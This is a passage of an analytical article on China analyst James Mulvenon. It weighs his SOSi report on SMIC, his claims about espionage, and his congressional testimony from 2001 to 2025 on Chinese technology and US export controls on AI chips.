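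By then the restrictions had begun. The Commerce Department told American chip companies in a letter that equipment sold to SMIC posed an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military use, Taylor reported for AFP in *China chip giant SMIC shares sink on US export controls* (2020). In early December the Pentagon named SMIC a "Communist Chinese military company", according to European Sanctions' *US Defence Dept identifies 4 Chinese military companies, including SMIC* (2020). Later that month the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, citing military-civil fusion and signs that it had dealings with "entities of concern" in China's arms industry.

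These reasons closely resemble the report's findings, and the timing suggests that the report may have helped the case for restrictions. But the Pentagon was considering the blacklist within weeks of the report, and both departments had access to secret intelligence, so they may have reached the same conclusion without it. Public evidence indicates that the report was part of the debate but doesn't show that it caused the decision.

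It is also hard to say who was right about SMIC's customers. CETC has both civilian and military businesses, so SMIC could have dealt with it and still believed its own denial. A chipmaker also may not know where all its chips end up. This uncertainty mattered less to the US government because the September letter was about the risk of military use, which requires less proof than an actual sale.

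SOSi published a similar report on the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. The report accuses the company and the Chinese state of using subsidies, espionage and illegal practices to win the market. SOSi's *China Aims to Dominate Flash Memory* (2021) promotes a Forbes article about the report.

### The Times interview and commercial interest

In an October 2025 interview with The Times, reported by NDTV, Mulvenon said he was getting "an enormous number of very sophisticated LinkedIn requests" from young Chinese women, and that two women had tried to enter a conference in Virginia on the risks of investing in China. The organisers turned them away, but the women "had all the information" about the event. He called the tactic "sex warfare".

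Neither NDTV nor Ynetnews reports any evidence that the women worked for an intelligence service. LinkedIn has many fake profiles, and many of those belong to ordinary swindlers. Mulvenon is a plausible target for Chinese intelligence and has studied espionage for three decades, so his suspicion deserves some weight, but a single anecdote is weak evidence of how common the tactic is.

In the same interview, he said that Chinese venture capital firms look for startups with Pentagon funding and buy stakes until foreign ownership is too high for the Pentagon to continue, a practice he calls "drafting". This claim is easier to test, because investigators could check it against ownership records and lists of Pentagon grants. Ynetnews cites a Senate committee's finding that six of the 25 largest recipients in a federal research programme for small businesses had "clear ties to China" and received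 nearly $180 million from the Pentagon in 2023-24. The finding suggests that the Pentagon's screening is weak, but it does not show that the investors meant to cut the companies off from Pentagon money, and these six were still receiving it.

Mulvenon's commercial interest in the threat he describes goes back well before Pamir. He spoke to the Senate in a personal capacity about the "unique value" of open-source intelligence, but he was recommending what his employer sold. CIRA likewise mentioned in its notice of the SMIC report that the analysts used SOSi's software. At the 2022 hearing, Murdick warned that Congress depends on outside experts who may have a conflict of interest. He wanted an independent government body with several hundred analysts and data collectors, which he thought might cost a couple of hundred million dollars.

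Readers can check some of Mulvenon's claims. The 1991 collection manual is available in English translation, American court files are public, and CIRA put a version of the SMIC report with footnotes online. Anyone who reads Chinese can also check the sources that are still accessible. These materials don't cover the reports he wrote for intelligence agencies, so outsiders can't tell how often his teams were wrong.

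## Testimony to Congress and the US-China Commission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, or US-China Commission, investigates how trade with China affects American security. Each of the four congressional leaders appoints three of its twelve members for two-year terms. It can recommend laws but not make them. It has held six to eight hearings a year since 2018, according to the commission's *Hearings*. It also pays for outside research and sends Congress an annual report. According to 2019 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the members approved eight of the previous 11 reports unanimously, and one member dissented in each of the other three years.

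The Commission and committees of Congress invite expert witnesses to testify. A witness submits a written statement, speaks for up to about ten minutes and takes questions. Members can challenge him and other witnesses can disagree, but he doesn't have to give sources, and nobody checks any he does give the way an opposing lawyer would.

Besides testifying, Mulvenon co-wrote a 2016 study of Chinese robotics for the Commission. When he appeared before it in March 2018, his linguists were finishing another study for it, on internet-connected devices. Larry Wortzel, who co-chaired that hearing, had long known Mulvenon from conferences on the PLA and had taken his oath as a commissioner on the day of Mulvenon's 2001 appearance.

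Hearing records show these appearances:

- December 7, 2001, US-China Commission, *China's Budget Issues and the Role of the PLA in the Economy*: the army's withdrawal from business.
- January 18, 2018, Senate Banking Committee, *CFIUS Reform*: stricter review of Chinese investment.
- March 8, 2018, US-China Commission, *Hearing on China, the United States, and Next Generation Connectivity*: 5G networks and connected devices.
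- December 12, 2018, Senate Judiciary Committee, *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*: informal transfers of American technology.
- January 27, 2022, US-China Commission, *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*: a panel on how Chinese leaders decide foreign and security policy.
- May 11, 2022, Senate Intelligence Committee: China's technology strategy and the value of open sources.
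- December 2, 2025, Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*: the PLA's use of AI and American chips.

Mulvenon appeared before the commission at least one other time. In March 2018 he reminded the commissioners that they had already heard him on how China uses technical standards as a trade weapon, and his 2001 testimony was on a different subject.

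### The army's businesses, 2001

In 2001 the commissioners were trying to estimate how much money the PLA had beyond its official budget. Mulvenon, then at RAND, submitted a chapter of *Soldiers of Fortune* and spoke about five "myths" about the PLA's exit from business, including that it had left the economy altogether. He said the PLA had kept 8,000 to 10,000 enterprises, more than the roughly 6,900 it had transferred or closed. It had kept farms and other small enterprises, as well as an airline, some railway assets and the telecommunications assets it wanted for its command networks.

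Commissioners then asked whether the PLA still ran companies abroad. Mulvenon and a few others had tracked such companies for six or seven years as a "closet hobby", using incorporation records and visits to addresses in Los Angeles, and he had found none in the United States since about 1997. The early ones had been easy to identify from names like "Poly USA". Wortzel asked him to name companies that served as cover for intelligence work, and he could not. He said he had looked for them and that "they are good at what they do". His answers left it unclear whether the companies were gone or only harder to find.

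He then argued more broadly that Chinese companies with deep military ties were already making telecommunications equipment at or near the state of the art, so the PLA no longer had to steal it as it had in the 1980s. He and his RAND colleagues later called this idea the "digital triangle". The remark is surprising given that he later co-wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, but he was speaking mainly about communications, where Chinese companies were catching up. He has not said anything as reassuring about chips.

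### Chinese equipment and American know-how, 2018

Mulvenon mostly described China in his 2001 testimony and made few recommendations, but by 2018 he was supporting specific bills. In January 2018 he urged the Senate Banking Committee to pass a bill widening the powers of CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment for security risks. He argued that Chinese buyers had learned to avoid review by licensing technology or forming joint ventures instead of buying companies outright.

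Chips were his main example. The American chipmaker AMD had licensed a processor design to a Chinese group, along with the know-how to reproduce it, and IBM had licensed parts of a server chip. Mulvenon wrote that China wanted such deals so that it could make the advanced chips Washington would not let American companies sell for Chinese supercomputers and, in the long run, depend less on American suppliers. In 2025 he again argued that China wanted to reduce this dependence, this time in relation to AI chips.

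The Commission's March hearing concerned 5G mobile networks, then still in testing, and everyday devices that connect to the internet. Mulvenon began with security cameras. Dahua, Hikvision and Foscam, the three largest Chinese makers, had all had serious security problems, often because owners never changed the default password. Foscam's cameras also connected to another Chinese company's network, a feature its manuals hardly mentioned. Hackers of any country could use these weaknesses, and Mulvenon gave no case in which Chinese intelligence had done so.

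His view of Huawei was milder than the 2005 RAND study might suggest. He told the commissioners that he considered it a legitimate, globally competitive company and "not a front company or a platform for Chinese intelligence", although people often assumed he wanted to keep it out of the United States. He worried that if Huawei won an American contract fairly and Beijing later asked for access to the network, Chinese law would prevent the company from refusing. He also asked whether Chinese security services might use their new laws to enter a Huawei support centre in Texas, a question he thought nobody had explored properly.

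In *China, the United States, and Next Generation Connectivity*, Mulvenon (2018) called it "likely inevitable" that AT&T, Verizon and Sprint would eventually use Huawei equipment, as several dozen small, mostly rural American carriers already did. He therefore proposed "resilience", which meant designing security on the assumption that the equipment was there. Inspecting it on arrival would not be enough, because later maintenance and upgrades gave an attacker a better opportunity. The forecast was wrong because US restrictions from 2019 onward kept Huawei out of the big networks, but the advice about upgrades still applies to any supplier.

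When commissioners questioned him, Mulvenon was more willing to exclude Huawei. He said that China reserved a third of its 5G market for Huawei and another third for ZTE, and that he saw no reason why the United States could not adopt an "exactly similar and reciprocal" rule. He also suggested copying a Chinese scheme that ranks networks by importance and requires domestic equipment in the most critical ones. These proposals are hard to reconcile with his view that Huawei was inevitable, unless he meant that the big carriers would buy from it only if Washington did nothing.

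His tone was much harsher that December, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that informal transfers of technology were a more serious threat than hacking or spying because American regulators could not see what was leaving the country. He said some 90 Chinese science and technology groups around the world helped with these transfers, and described those in the United States as "a fifth column of de facto agents". Such groups can have hundreds or thousands of members, and he offered no way to tell which members pass on secrets. He also attached little evidence, giving only two endnotes, one to his own book and the other an unfinished reminder to cite four articles.

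### The 2025 statement on AI

On December 2, 2025, Mulvenon was one of four witnesses before the Senate subcommittee that deals with East Asia. He first said that the PLA wants to move from "informatization", its term for networks and computers, to "intelligentization", or building its forces around AI. Networks let a headquarters collect reports from satellites, ships and aircraft, but officers still have to read them and decide what to do. The PLA wants software to do more of that work, at the speed of the network.

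Mulvenon wrote that the PLA was building the core command systems of its entire military this way, including the Integrated Command Platform. He thought the change would matter most in surveillance and targeting, which the PLA considers critical to defeating the "strong enemy", its term for the United States. All this takes large numbers of AI chips and data centers. He also wrote that the PLA was already deploying AI "throughout its military", including large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Evidence that the PLA wants such systems is much easier to find in Chinese documents than evidence that it has them in service.

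Second, Mulvenon attacked Western industry leaders' argument that the PLA doesn't need American AI chips and could not rely on them anyway, because Washington might cut off the supply. He replied that the PLA was already designing American technology into its systems, mainly because it performs better and uses less power than Chinese equivalents. Third, he said the United States cannot "addict" China to American technology, because Beijing does not intend to stay dependent.

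He referred to "ample open-source evidence" and "authoritative open sources" but cited none, while his 2018 Banking Committee statement had more than 35 footnotes. The omission is strange for someone whose method depends on public records, and it means readers must rely largely on his reputation to accept the second point, the most specific of the three. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported on the 2025 hearing and quoted two senators and two of the other witnesses, but none of Mulvenon's answers.

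### Whether the PLA wants, uses or needs American chips

The PLA plausibly wants American chips, since they are better and civilian Chinese companies plainly want them. The South China Morning Post reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has quoted the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money. Researchers at a military laboratory doing similar work would probably feel the same. Tenders that name American chips would be the obvious place to check.

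It is harder to establish how the PLA uses the chips. Even if they arrive, training an experimental model on them in a laboratory is far from relying on them for a command system in war. Mulvenon also pointed to press reports of widespread smuggling, which he took to mean that the PLA could get the most advanced chips in "production level quantities". The evidence of smuggling has since become stronger. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Smuggling shows that chips reach China, but the buyers could be the PLA, its contractors or AI companies with no military work, and the quantities that reach the military could be small.

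Mulvenon's argument doesn't establish that the PLA needs American chips. If the PLA chooses them because they are faster and use less power, it could still switch to Chinese chips with some loss of performance. Nvidia took the opposite view in January 2026, when it answered the House committee's claims about DeepSeek by saying that China has ample chips of its own. Nvidia isn't a neutral source either, because it wants to sell in China.

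At the 2025 hearing, Senator Chris Coons cited an estimate by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, against more than 10 million for the United States and its allies. That is too few for a country that wants to compete in AI, but an army with first claim on them could probably equip many command centres, so the PLA may have enough. Imports of American chips would still help the PLA indirectly, because each one that goes to a civilian company frees a Chinese chip for military use, and because the PLA can draw on what civilian companies develop.

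This seems to me the stronger case for controls, and it does not depend on finding Nvidia's products in a PLA headquarters.

### Selling chips to slow Chinese rivals

The White House has defended chip sales to China on the ground that they slow China's own chipmakers. Each order that goes to Nvidia deprives Huawei of income and experience, and engineers who learn to program American chips have less reason to switch. Mulvenon answered that Beijing will replace Nvidia as soon as it can, whatever Washington sells. He cited solar power as a precedent, where American companies had counted on keeping China dependent on their supply chain, but state-backed Chinese rivals pushed them out of China and then undersold them elsewhere.

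Mulvenon is probably right that Beijing intends to replace foreign suppliers, as its industrial plans have stated for years. But he overstated its record by writing that China had succeeded "in every case". Chips are a partial exception, since China's output was still small, as Coons described, after years of subsidy. Selling chips to China could delay Chinese chipmakers even if it never makes China dependent. Washington has to weigh that delay against what Chinese AI developers, and perhaps the PLA, could do with the chips in the meantime, and Mulvenon did not try to estimate either.

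He recommended enforcing existing export controls, cooperating with other democracies, and using national industrial planning to make American AI technology dominant worldwide. As with the 5G market in 2018, the planning proposal borrows from the Chinese methods he criticises. He did not give costs or name the agencies that would do the planning.

The other witnesses were more specific about where controls fail. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that China can design decent chips but cannot make them, so controls on chipmaking equipment matter most. Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, agreed that those controls had gaps and warned that the United States loses control of a chip once it enters China. He said that engineers and electricity also matter, and export controls hardly affect either. The fourth witness, Tarun Chhabra, headed national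 security policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers. No chipmaker testified, so nobody there spoke for the industry leaders whom Mulvenon had called wrong.

Coons and the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Ricketts, planned a bill to write the existing limits on chip sales into law for 30 months. But later that month, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25 percent, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. His administration approved the sales in January 2026.

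Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for chips going to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Mulvenon had asked for enforcement of existing controls, but enforcement alone would not have closed this gap, because those controls did not cover it.
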